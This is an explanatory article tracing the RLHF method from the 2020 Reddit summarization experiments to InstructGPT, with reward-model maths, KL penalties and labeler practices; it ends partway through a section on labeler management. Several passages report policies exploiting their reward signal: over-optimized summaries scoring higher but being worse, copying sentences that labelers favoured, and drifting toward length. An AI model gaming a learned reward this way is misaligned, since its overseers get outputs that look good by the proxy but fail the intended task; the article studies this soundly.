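# What InstructGPT and later AI assistants took from the summarization experiments with human feedback

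## The summarization experiments and the method they established

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which output a person would prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI used the method to teach language models to summarize posts from the discussion site Reddit. Two years later OpenAI used it to train the InstructGPT models, the direct predecessors of its chatbot ChatGPT, to follow many kinds of instructions.

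A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by choosing one token after another. Pretraining on a large body of internet text makes it good at continuing text, but doesn't by itself make it good at a particular task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to improve models at one such task, writing short English summaries. They chose it because they thought nobody could measure the quality of a summary well without asking people.

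### Why imitation and word overlap fall short

At the time, researchers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model to reproduce reference summaries written by people, then scored it with ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with the reference. Stiennon and colleagues regarded both the training objective and the metric as rough proxies for quality. Imitation training raises the probability of the human text token by token, without distinguishing important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate bad references along with good ones. During training the model always continues a person's text, but in use it continues its own, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on.

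One post from the paper shows what counting shared words can miss. A 20-year-old woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other, so she has no shifts this week. She asks how to make amends with the boss, who likes her employees scared. An imitation-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) wrote that she had "been scheduled for the wrong week", which is false. Its summary still shares "boss", "schedule", "scheduled" and "week" with the woman's own summary, and ROUGE gives credit for each. Human evaluators gave the model's summary an overall score of 3 out of 7 and the woman's a 6.

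ROUGE also predicted the preferences of labelers (people paid to judge or write outputs) poorly across many comparisons. In pairs of summaries from the imitation-trained models, the one labelers preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from the model trained with human feedback, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance, so ROUGE stopped predicting labelers' preferences as the summaries improved.

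### From Atari games to instructions

Learning a reward from comparisons began outside language tasks. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well a system did, and for many tasks nobody can write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead learned the reward from human judgments on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach behaviors like a backflip, which a person can recognize at once but would struggle to specify or demonstrate.

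In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make its prose more cheerful or more descriptive. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences, and the researchers found that the labelers judged quality differently from them. Stiennon and colleagues kept the 2019 reward formula but used larger models and collected comparisons in large batches, rather than continuously during training as the earlier project had.

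Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, extended the procedure to entire books. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT and stated that their methodology follows the 2019 and 2020 papers. The five papers in this line of work share many authors. Paul Christiano is on all five, Jeff Wu on the last four, Long Ouyang and Ryan Lowe on the last three, and Jan Leike on the first and the last two. Several people who built the summarization system therefore also wrote the InstructGPT paper.

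### The method, followed through one post

Stiennon and colleagues started with pretrained models in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a pretrained model to imitate example outputs. The examples were the summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts under the label "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). From a public collection of about 3 million posts, they kept 123,169 whose summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long. They had listed the faults of this kind of imitation, but here it only had to produce a model competent enough to improve on. They then trained a copy of that model further. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it gives each possible summary of a post a probability. A second copy, the reference policy, stayed frozen.

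Next the researchers sampled summaries. For the post about the two jobs, these could come from the SFT model, the current version of the policy, the woman's own TL;DR and various baselines. A labeler read the post with two of these summaries and chose the better one. Each such choice is a comparison. Suppose one summary is the false one about the wrong week, and the other is what the finished 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model wrote. The second summary correctly reports that the woman was not scheduled at all, and it received full marks for accuracy in the evaluation. A careful labeler would presumably choose it.

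Asking people to choose between summaries has an advantage over asking them to grade each one, because Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores. Their tests on synthetic tasks also suggested that comparisons provide almost as much information as scores. Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

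#### The reward model

People cannot judge every summary a policy writes in the course of training, so a model has to stand in for them. A reward model takes a post and a summary and returns a single number that predicts human preference. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the SFT model by adding a final layer that outputs one score, and trained it on the comparisons with this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

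Here $x$ is the post, $y_w$ the summary the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $r_\theta$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\theta$. The expectation averages over the comparisons in the dataset. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability, with equal scores giving 50%. If the accurate summary scores 2 points higher than the false one, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. The loss on that comparison is about 0.13 if the labeler does prefer it, and about 2.13 if the labeler chooses the false summary, in which case training pulls the two scores toward each other.

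Christiano and colleagues compared this arrangement to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other. Here too, predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0.

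Tests on altered summaries give some idea of what the reward model had learned. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. When labelers made small improvements to summaries, it scored the improved version higher about 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred that version about 84% of the time. However, the model was biased toward longer summaries. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

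#### PPO and the KL penalty

The last step trained the policy against the reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a summary of a post, one token at a time, and receives a score only once the summary is complete. PPO then raises the probability of token choices that led to a better score than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how far any single update can shift these probabilities, which keeps one lucky or unlucky batch from ruining the model. OpenAI reported in its plain-language account of the project that training ran for 1 million episodes, in each of which the policy wrote one summary and received a score.

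That limit applies to each update, and many small updates can still carry a policy a long way. Stiennon and colleagues therefore changed the reward itself:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the policy in training gives to a summary, divided by the probability that the frozen SFT model gives to the same summary. Its logarithm, averaged over the summaries the policy writes, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The deduction is therefore called a KL penalty, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets how large it is for a given divergence.

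In the main runs $\beta$ was 0.05. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended up with an average log-ratio of 14. A policy assigns a summary with that log-ratio about 1.2 million times the probability that the SFT model does, which over 40 tokens means making each token about 1.4 times as likely. The penalty is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points. If the accurate summary of the scheduling post scores 2 points higher than the false one and only the accurate one incurs this penalty, it still leads by 1.3 points, so the shift toward it is worthwhile. A log-ratio of 250 would bring a penalty of 12.5 points, more than any plausible gain in quality could offset. Stiennon and colleagues produced a policy with a KL divergence of 250 in a separate experiment on an earlier reward model, to see what happens when optimization goes too far.

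"Learning to summarize from human feedback" gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages the policy to explore, deterring it from settling on a single way of writing. It also keeps the policy's summaries close to the kind the reward model saw in training, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Ziegler and colleagues had also needed the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labelers judged only the style of a continuation.

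How strong a tether is this? Ziegler and colleagues wrote down the policy that would maximize the penalized reward exactly:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. In most of their experiments, the reference was the pretrained model. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a 2-point lead in reward becomes a factor of $e^{40}$, more than $10^{17}$. At that setting, the formula alone would allow the policy to drift very far from the reference. The distances in the main runs were modest, probably partly because training stopped well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues saw such a shortfall in their own runs, and more training largely closed it.

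Stiennon and colleagues intended to repeat the cycle of sampling, comparing, fitting a reward model and running PPO, with each new policy supplying summaries for the next batch of comparisons. In practice, they chose which models to sample from as the project went along. The final results are based on the fourth generation of reward models.

#### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. It draws N summaries from a fixed model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score, so every finished summary requires N drafts. The KL divergence from the original model depends only on N. It equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 1.2 for N = 8 and just 5.2 for N = 512. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at equal average reward, labelers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved farther from the SFT model to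 reach that reward.

Best-of-N also allowed a fair comparison between the learned reward and ROUGE, because the same procedure can select for either. Selecting for ROUGE improved summaries less, and the improvement peaked sooner.

### What the trained models achieved

The main measure was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one the Reddit user had written. They preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation. Feedback improved quality more than a tenfold increase in size did. OpenAI reported a rate of about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model.

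Length accounts for part of this. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies' summaries grew toward the maximum length the task allowed. To control for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each labeler's choice from which systems had written the summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal length. After this correction, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained roughly a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

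Ratings on a 7-point scale gave a similar result. Summaries from the larger feedback model received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its supervised counterpart and 23% for the Reddit users. The biggest gain was in coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary included.

Beating the Reddit users' summaries is a fairly low bar, since people write a TL;DR quickly and without particular care, and OpenAI itself said its models had likely not reached human-level performance. The comparison with supervised training is also uneven, because the feedback models drew on thousands of hours of labelers' work, while the supervised ones learned from whatever Reddit users had posted. A fairer test would have trained supervised models on well-written summaries that cost as much to collect as the feedback. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this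 and said they could not afford it. Their results show that the method as a whole worked, but not how much of the gain came from learning on comparisons and how much from careful human data of any sort.

They then tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with no further training. The models' pretraining data had included news, but all the human feedback was about Reddit posts. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model averaged 5.25 out of 7. A model of the same size that had only imitated Reddit summaries averaged 4.41, and one fine-tuned on the news summaries averaged 5.40 with much longer summaries. The feedback model had evidently learned something about summarizing that applied beyond Reddit.

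The news test is lenient, though. Copying the first three sentences of an article scored 6.23, well above the human-written references at 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues examined the cases where labelers most strongly preferred the copied sentences and found that many of the references left out a key point or contained information absent from the article. They had trained on Reddit partly because copying does well on news but badly on Reddit posts.

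Stiennon and colleagues also gave two warnings about the method. As they optimized policies more strongly against a reward model, labelers at first liked the summaries more, then less, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. The method also relies on people to tell better outputs from worse ones, so they thought it was particularly hard to know whether a system is doing what its designers intend on tasks where people cannot easily judge the result.

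## What InstructGPT's paper kept, changed and dropped in the training method

InstructGPT's training algorithm is largely the one used for the Reddit summaries. Ouyang and colleagues replaced nearly all the training data, changed the size of the reward model and several settings, and added one term to the quantity the policy maximizes. They also worked at a much larger scale, training versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, while the largest policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained with human feedback had 6.7 billion.

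The two papers and their appendices show what the researchers did at each step and, where they gave reasons, why. We can't tell from them which differences made InstructGPT work, because too many things changed at once, including the task, and Ouyang and colleagues did not report a run that used the 2020 settings on the new data.

| Part of the method | Summarization, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Stated reason for the change |
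|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of steps | SFT, reward model, PPO | Same | |
| Reward model's loss | Pairwise | Pairwise, averaged over each prompt's pairs | Prevents overfitting |
| Reward | One score per summary | One score per response | |
| KL penalty | Toward the SFT model | Toward an SFT model | |
| Value network | Separate, copied from the reward model | Same | |
| Zero point of the reward | Average Reddit summary | Average labeler demonstration | |
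| Prompts | Reddit posts | Customer and labeler-written prompts | Broad range of instructions |
| Imitation data | 123,169 posts with scraped summaries | About 13,000 prompts with labeler demonstrations | None given |
| Labeler's task | Choose between 2 outputs | Rank 4 to 9 outputs | Faster collection |
| Reward model size | Same as the policy | 6 billion for every policy | Larger ones unstable and costly |
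| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.02 | Best ratings at about 0.01 to 0.02 |
| PPO episodes | 1 million | 256,000 | More did not help at 1.3 billion parameters |
| Passes over each PPO batch | 4 | 1 | None given |
| Updates on pretraining text | None | Added, with γ = 27.8 | Repairs losses on other tasks |
| Length filter on imitation data | 24 to 48 tokens | None | None given |

### The shared core

Both projects trained a model by imitation, fitted a reward model to human comparisons with the pairwise loss, and ran PPO against that reward model, which scored only complete outputs.

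The KL penalty, by contrast, applied at every token of an InstructGPT response. This doesn't change its total. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithms add up:

$$\log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens the policy generated before it. Applying the penalty at each token lets PPO attribute it to the choices that moved the policy away from the reference.

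PPO also compares each score with an expected score. A value network supplies that expectation by predicting, partway through an output, what the final reward will be. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used one network as both policy and value function. Stiennon and colleagues separated the two after finding that early updates to the value function could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. In their test, the separate networks reached a higher reward. They started the value network as a copy of the reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same. This is a sensible starting point, since a model that can score finished answers can presumably be adapted more easily to predict the score of an unfinished one.

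The summarization project used the same supervised model as the baseline in evaluations, the starting point for PPO and the reference for the KL penalty. InstructGPT's paper splits these roles between two kinds of model and calls both SFT. The baseline was trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs (complete passes through the data). The model used as the starting point for PPO and the reference for the KL penalty was trained on them for only 2, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The paper's comparisons of InstructGPT with "SFT" therefore don't quite compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

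### Prompts from customers and demonstrations from labelers

In the summarization experiments, Reddit users had supplied both the posts and the summaries. OpenAI had no ready collection of good responses to general instructions, and at first it had few instructions either. Customers who used the original GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, a service that lets outside developers run its models, seldom submitted plain instructions because GPT-3 was not trained to follow them.

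Labelers wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several example queries and answers, and some were based on uses that people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API. OpenAI trained an initial model on demonstrations alone and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers who tried it in the Playground, OpenAI's web interface for experimenting with models, supplied most of the prompts for the later stages. OpenAI showed them a recurring notice that it could use their prompts for training.

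Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, capped the number of prompts from any one user at 200, and filtered personal information out of the training set. They also split the data so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets, which kept a model from doing well on the test merely by having learned a particular user's habits.

The earlier project covered only summarization, which made up 4.2% of the customer prompts in the InstructGPT reward model's dataset. Generating text, such as stories or advertisements, accounted for 45.6%, open questions for 12.4% and brainstorming for 11.2%. The rest included chat, rewriting, classification and extracting information. More than 96% of the dataset was in English.

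The sources of the prompts also varied from step to step, as they had not in the Reddit project:

| Training stage | Labeler-written prompts | Customer prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The imitation stage thus used mostly prompts that labelers had invented, while reinforcement learning used only prompts from customers. The SFT prompts were also longer, averaging 408 tokens compared with 166 for the PPO prompts. Labelers wrote fewer than 11,295 distinct instructions, because when an instruction came with several examples, the researchers made multiple training items from it by putting different sets of examples in the prompt.

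InstructGPT's supervised baseline learned from responses that paid labelers wrote for that purpose, which partly addresses a weakness in the 2020 comparison. The new comparison is still not the equal-cost test that Stiennon and colleagues wanted. Labelers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts but ranked several outputs for each of 33,000, so the demonstrations and rankings probably took different amounts of work.

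### From pairs to rankings

InstructGPT's labelers ranked between 4 and 9 responses to a prompt instead of choosing between two, which let the researchers collect comparisons faster. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had similarly asked labelers to pick the best of four outputs, to spread the effort of reading a prompt over more options. Picking the best of four gives three comparisons, since the winner beats each of the others, while ranking all four gives six.

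In general, a ranking of $K$ outputs without ties produces this many comparisons:

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. InstructGPT's 33,207 training prompts would therefore give between about 200,000 comparisons, if every prompt had four outputs, and 1.2 million, if every prompt had nine. The actual number was somewhat lower because the researchers discarded ties, but it was still well above the 64,832 comparisons in the published Reddit dataset.

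The extra comparisons add less information than independent ones would, because they overlap. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the comparison between A and C adds nothing. Nine outputs can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information. The 36 comparisons therefore give the reward model no more information than 19 independent yes-or-no answers could.

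Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset and trained on them as if they were unrelated. It improved on the training data but got worse on comparisons outside that data. In a set of nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons, so after shuffling it can contribute to as many as eight separate updates in one pass. This had much the same effect as training for more than one epoch, which also made the project's reward models overfit quickly.

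The solution was to keep all the comparisons from a prompt together and use them in one update. The loss became:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\right]$$

The part in brackets is the pairwise loss from the summarization work. The new factor in front divides by the number of comparisons a prompt provides. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would carry six times the weight of one with four.

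Suppose nine responses start with equal scores. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by the same amount. The top response wins all eight of its comparisons, so every push raises its score. The fifth response wins four and loses four, so its pushes cancel. When the comparisons share one update, the reward model adjusts only to these net results. If they were spread across separate updates, the model would adjust to the fifth response eight times, four times upward and four times downward, giving it repeated chances to memorize that text.

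Grouping also saves computation, because the reward model processes each of the nine responses only once and reuses the scores in all 36 comparisons. Each batch contained 64 prompts, and so up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that grouping stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. They still trained for only one epoch, because further passes quickly made the reward model worse.

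### One reward model for policies of every size

Stiennon and colleagues made the reward model and value network the same size as the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for all their policies, including the one with 175 billion. The value network also had 6 billion parameters in every run.

The InstructGPT paper reports that reward models with 175 billion parameters could potentially predict preferences better, but were less stable to train and therefore poor starting points for the value network. They would also have required much more compute during PPO, which uses four models: the policy, its frozen reference, the reward model and the value network. The largest run involved 362 billion parameters in total because the reward model and value network had only 6 billion each, compared with 700 billion if all four had been full size.

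In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model trained stably over a wide range of learning rates (the size of the steps that training takes) and led to equally strong policies. Using the same reward model throughout also helped researchers compare InstructGPT models of different sizes, since differences between them could not come from their reward models. However, the 2020 experiments had found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, at sizes up to 13 billion parameters. The decision looks like a practical compromise, and it meant that the largest policy learned from a reward model with about one twenty-ninth as many parameters.

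The paper is inconsistent about where this reward model came from. The main text says the researchers started from the SFT model, as in 2020. The appendix says the final reward model started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets, a choice made mostly for historical reasons. The difference probably matters little, because the researchers found similar results when they started from GPT-3 or the SFT model.

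### Why the two KL coefficients are not directly comparable

The coefficient $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, fell from 0.05 to 0.02. The two values were used with different rewards and different lengths of text, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the policy was held less closely to the reference.

The scale of the reward matters because the policy that maximizes the penalized reward depends only on the ratio $r/\beta$. Doubling both every score and $\beta$ leaves that policy unchanged. With the summarization project's $\beta$ of 0.05, a lead of 2 points gives a ratio of 40, the same as a lead of 0.8 points at $\beta$ = 0.02. If the InstructGPT reward model typically separated good responses from bad ones by proportionally smaller margins, the lower coefficient would constrain the policy just as strongly.

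The method does not fix the margins between reward scores in advance. A reward model's scores end up far apart where labelers' choices are easy to predict and close together where they are hard to predict, and there is no reason to expect the same gaps for Reddit summaries as for the full range of customers' requests to GPT-3. Ziegler and colleagues had rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1. Both later papers describe only shifting the zero point, which does not affect the spread.

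Length matters because the penalty adds up over tokens. The larger summarization policy's average log-ratio of 14 works out at 0.35 per token for a 40-token summary. Suppose an InstructGPT policy moved equally far from its reference on each token:

| Length of output | Log-ratio at 0.35 per token | β | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens (Reddit summary) | 14 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 40 tokens | 14 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
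| 88 tokens | 30.8 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 300 tokens | 105 | 0.02 | 2.10 |

The third row uses the average length of the demonstrations that labelers wrote for customer prompts. At that length, the penalty nearly matches the one in the summarization project, and beyond 100 tokens it is larger despite the lower coefficient. InstructGPT could write up to 1,000 tokens. The same $\beta$ can therefore constrain long answers more strongly than one-line answers.

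It would be better to compare policies by their KL divergence from the starting model than by the coefficient $\beta$. Stiennon and colleagues published the divergence of their policies, but Ouyang and colleagues gave only the coefficient, from which the divergence can't be calculated. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen one. Ouyang and colleagues chose 0.02 after a test in which labelers' ratings were best with coefficients of about 0.01 and 0.02.

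### Fewer episodes and fewer passes

Stiennon and colleagues ran 1 million PPO episodes, and Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000. Ouyang and colleagues still repeated their prompts more often, because they had only about 31,000 and used each roughly eight times. Stiennon and colleagues could use about 273,000 training posts for this step, because PPO doesn't need human-written summaries, and they used each between three and four times.

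InstructGPT also made only one pass over each batch of responses, where the summarization project had made four, as Ziegler and colleagues had. PPO can train the policy on the same batch several times, which makes fuller use of responses that take a lot of compute to generate. But the policy changes as it learns, so by the second pass the responses no longer reflect exactly what it would write. PPO can still work with some of this mismatch because it limits shifts in probability, which for InstructGPT meant 20% in either direction.

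Together, the two changes cut the number of times training used an episode by a factor of about 16, from 4 million to 256,000. The researchers explained the number of episodes but not the single pass. They did not find longer training helpful with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and they left open whether larger models or more prompts would change that.

Reinforcement learning took far less computing than pretraining. Training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second sustained for a day. The InstructGPT figure includes the pretraining updates mixed into reinforcement learning, the one component that the 2020 summarization experiments did not have.

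### The added pretraining term

Early InstructGPT policies lost ground on public tests of reading comprehension, translation and other language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, because training a model to follow human preferences came at the cost of other abilities. They worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models. Their remedy was to keep training the policy on ordinary pretraining text while PPO was running, in a variant they named PPO-ptx. The full objective is:

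$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(z)\big]$$

$R(x,y)$ is the penalized reward from the summarization project, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. The first expectation averages it over prompts and the policy's responses. In the second expectation, $z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. This term is higher when the policy gives that text a high probability, which was also the pretraining objective. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the weight on this term, and setting it to 0 gives plain PPO. Unless the paper specifies otherwise, "InstructGPT" means a model trained with PPO-ptx.

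The researchers chose $\gamma$ = 27.8 after trying a range of values, and it seemed to work well for all three model sizes. This coefficient multiplies a different quantity from $\beta$, which was 0.02, so its larger value doesn't mean that pretraining text dominated.

The policy trained on eight pieces of pretraining text for every episode. For each group of 64 episodes, the researchers computed a PPO update and a pretraining update, multiplied the pretraining update by 27.8, and applied the sum. This doubled the training time. They regarded the eight-to-one ratio as a compromise between speed and how well the policy retained its ability to predict ordinary text.

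The KL penalty and the pretraining term both limit how much training changes the policy, but they act on different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with its reference only on responses to customer prompts. A policy could stay close to the reference there and still lose some skill at tasks those prompts rarely involve, such as French translation. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text. Raising the KL coefficient instead of adding this term did not fully reverse the losses.

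### The reward model as a tool for choosing models

The InstructGPT researchers also used their reward model outside reinforcement learning, to select the final version of the supervised baseline. The baseline's loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first epoch, which is normally a reason to stop training. But both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving with more training, so the researchers trained for 16 epochs. They selected the final version by reward model score because it predicted human preferences better than the loss did. Stiennon and colleagues had trained their supervised models for a single epoch.

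The InstructGPT researchers also used the reward model to choose other baselines. Two were versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. For these, the reward model was used to pick which checkpoint (saved stage of training) to evaluate. A third was GPT-3 with a passage of text added before each prompt to encourage it to follow instructions. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a good passage, and the team used the one that led GPT-3 to the highest reward.

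This gave every baseline a chance to appear at its best by the reward model's score. That score was not a neutral standard, because the reward model was trained on data from the same group of labelers and many of the same kinds of prompts as InstructGPT. The procedure could have passed over a FLAN checkpoint that was better in some way the reward model undervalued. For the PPO policies, the researchers used human ratings to choose among learning rates. A reward model would be a poor guide there, since the policies were trained to maximize its score.

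### The missing length filter

Stiennon and colleagues filtered the Reddit summaries by length partly for quality, because they had noticed that summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor. They later checked this by scoring the discarded summaries with their reward model, and found that these averaged more than half a point lower.

The filter also made the correction for length possible, because the human summaries it kept were about as long as the ones the feedback-trained policies wrote.

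InstructGPT's paper has neither a comparable length filter nor a length-corrected preference rate. It gives no reason, although an obvious one is that no single range of lengths suits both a one-word classification and a short story. The researchers could still have compared responses to the same prompt and adjusted for the difference in length, as the summarization project did. Some unknown part of labelers' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 may reflect length, as it had in the summarization project.

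### Repeated rounds on paper and in practice

Both papers describe repeating the cycle of collecting comparisons and training with each new policy, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of text it has to score. Ziegler and colleagues had evidence that this matters for summarization. In 71% of comparisons, labelers preferred a policy whose reward model was continually trained on new outputs to one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's outputs. Updating the reward model made no clear difference on the simpler style tasks.

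Ouyang and colleagues note that most of their comparisons came from supervised policies, with some from PPO policies. The summarization project had a similar balance. By a count from the table in its appendix, about 63% of the comparisons behind the final reward models involved only summaries from supervised models and Reddit users. Another 14% included a best-of-N summary but none from PPO, and 23% included at least one PPO summary.

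In the summarization experiments, more than 8,000 comparisons were between two summaries from the same recent PPO policy. Those policies had KL divergences of 9.4 and 19 from the supervised model, and the final policies were at 14 and 18. The reward models used to train the final policies had therefore been trained on summaries about as far from the supervised model as those they would have to score. Ouyang and colleagues published no such breakdown for InstructGPT, so it is unclear whether its reward model was trained on similarly distant outputs. If it was trained on few of them, it would have depended more on the KL penalty to keep the policy's responses within the range it could score reliably.

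## How the labelers were hired, trained and checked

A reward model learns the standard its labelers apply, which may not be the one the researchers intended. OpenAI's researchers found this in 2019, when labelers strongly preferred summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Much of how labelers were managed in the 2020 summarization project was a response to this problem, and the InstructGPT team kept most of those practices.

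### The 2019 mismatch

Ziegler and colleagues bought their labels from Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They explained the summarization task with a few lines of instructions and about 100 comparisons of their own. The instructions said that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. They said that a bad one included information absent from the text, but they did not discourage copying from it.

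The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

Labelers preferred copied text partly because copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from each source and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only by imitation. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy, so choosing copied text was often reasonable. But accuracy doesn't explain why they also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers mainly checked for copying, which takes much less time than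 judging a summary.

To check quality, Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, collected questions on which several of them agreed, and mixed these into the work of a larger pool of freelancers. Freelancers who did badly on these questions lost the work. This check catches people who answer carelessly, but it is much weaker against a shortcut that the trusted labelers share, because a freelancer who took the same shortcut would pass. Scale sometimes compared answers with the researchers' own, but only on a few questions.

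The researchers later measured agreement on 100 questions per task, with two of them answering each one. Each question offered four outputs, so random choices would agree 25% of the time:

| Who is compared | Positive story continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A labeler and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On the story task, labelers agreed with researchers more often than with each other, as you would expect from people who share the researchers' aim but make more mistakes. On summaries they agreed with each other more than with researchers, which suggests they shared a different standard. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 points, so this is only a hint. (The paper's main text reports 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers on summaries, but the table in its appendix gives 38%.)

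Continuous collection made poor labeling hard to catch in time. By the time Scale found a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run finished.

One night, while the researchers slept, a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, the kind that labelers rated lowest. The researchers later suggested letting labelers stop a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord.

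### Batches and close contact

The switch to batches gave Stiennon and colleagues time to check the labels before using them.

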